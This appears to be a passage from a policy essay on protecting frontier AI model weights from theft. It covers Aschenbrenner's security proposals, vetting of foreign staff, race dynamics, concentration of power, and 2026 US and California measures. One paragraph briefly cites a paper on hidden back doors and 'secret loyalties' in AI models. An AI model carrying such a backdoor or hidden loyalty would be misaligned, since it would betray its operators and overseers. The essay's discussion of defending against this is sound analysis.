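Governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner concedes that the American government's record is imperfect, and his list of what spies have achieved includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files. American officials attributed the theft, discovered in 2015 at the Office of Personnel Management, to China. The files came from the vetting system he wants to extend to AI researchers, so the theft gave Chinese intelligence details of the debts, relatives and foreign contacts of millions of people with clearances. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and strict limits on what each worker could know, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

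Government security could still be worthwhile despite its past failures, since by the calculation above it only has to reduce the risk by enough to cover its cost. But those failures make it hard to believe that it would bring the risk down to single digits, especially for methods that an employee can memorize.

Foreign staff present a more practical difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive secrets at ISL5 to people within one country's clearance system, and would not routinely share them with foreign nationals. Thiergart says an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens, and some may hold positions that nobody else could fill. She would rather admit anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass a new kind of vetting.

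A lab would also need government involvement to exclude people for their nationality, because it may not legally do so on its own initiative. Federal law allows employers to hire only citizens when another law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. Government involvement could therefore give a lab legal permission to do what RAND describes, but it would not replace the excluded researchers. Losing them could easily slow a lab by more than 10 per cent. Some would probably take what they know to competitors abroad, so the rule could also cause leaks.

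Another worry is that talk of a race helps to start one. Aschenbrenner wrote that China's leaders probably did not yet appreciate the importance of AGI, but he did so in a widely read public essay arguing that AGI would decide military power and that American labs were easy to steal from. If he was right about what those leaders knew, the essay may have helped to inform them. A national project would be a much stronger signal, even if it were secret. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb when American journals stopped publishing research on fission.

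Aschenbrenner can answer that China would have worked this out anyway. He also thinks a comfortable lead would make the race less dangerous. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could pause to make its most powerful systems safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. That is plausible if China tolerates the lead. But a country that can't steal a dangerous technology has more reason to sabotage it, and Thiergart expects the temptation to do so to grow on both sides as AI begins to improve itself. The objection applies more to Aschenbrenner's language than to the security measures he proposes, because a company can isolate its servers and check its employees without anyone announcing a contest for military supremacy.

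The objection about power is harder to answer. A government project would put the most capable AI systems under a small group of officials and executives, and employees who talked would risk prison. Because the work would be compartmentalized, few people could see what the whole project was doing. Under the penalties he recommends, Aschenbrenner himself might have been prosecuted, not just dismissed, over the planning document he shared with outside researchers, if officials had decided that it contained protected secrets.

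Better-designed rules could reduce this danger. RAND's measures include protected channels for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden back doors and "secret loyalties" in AI models, recommends security standards that would protect models against tampering as well as theft. Such protection matters more if few outsiders can inspect the models. One could also argue that leaving the technology with a handful of private companies concentrates power too, and that voters and courts have at least some control over a government. Most of the danger comes from the government owning or directing the work. Government help with vetting employees, sharing intelligence and testing defences would be much less risky.

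### What the American government required in 2026

In 2026 the federal government intervened in the labs' business more forcefully than before, but its best-known actions concerned who could use new models. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework to check the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that participation was voluntary and that officials were still designing the framework later that month. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, but objected to making this the normal procedure.

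The Commerce Department treated Anthropic more harshly, ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic said the order included no specific details of the security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). The company took both models offline altogether. The department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

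The episode shows that the government can act against a lab within days. It also shows how blunt a rule based on nationality can be, since the company withdrew the models from Americans too. But restricting who may use a model doesn't prevent its theft. Stronger restrictions may even make the weights more attractive to thieves by closing off other routes to the models, the effect Anthropic described.

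Federal work on theft itself has mostly produced guidance. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published a non-binding draft on the security of AI data centres and invited comments until 25 September. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares the threats to these buildings with existing protections. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres, and notes that it offers basic recommendations.

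NIST is also hearing from people who want much stronger protection. The agenda for a workshop it organised on the subject (NIST, 2026) includes Thiergart on the SL5 draft, a RAND researcher on a standard for SL3, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a framework of its own. Current standards leave a gap for this work to fill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, they rarely require enough protection against stray electronic signals. Both RAND's higher levels and the SL5 draft treat such signals as a way for a state to steal secrets.

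*AI Integrity* proposes keeping these standards voluntary, to give companies clear guidance without rigid mandates. Voluntary standards would help labs that want better security but don't know what to build. They would do little about the incentive to underspend, because a lab could still move faster by ignoring them.

California has gone slightly further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law makes it harder for a company to have no plan, but it doesn't specify which attackers the plan must stop. A lab could comply with a plan for either SL2 or SL5, and a lab that chose SL5 would still bear the cost alone.
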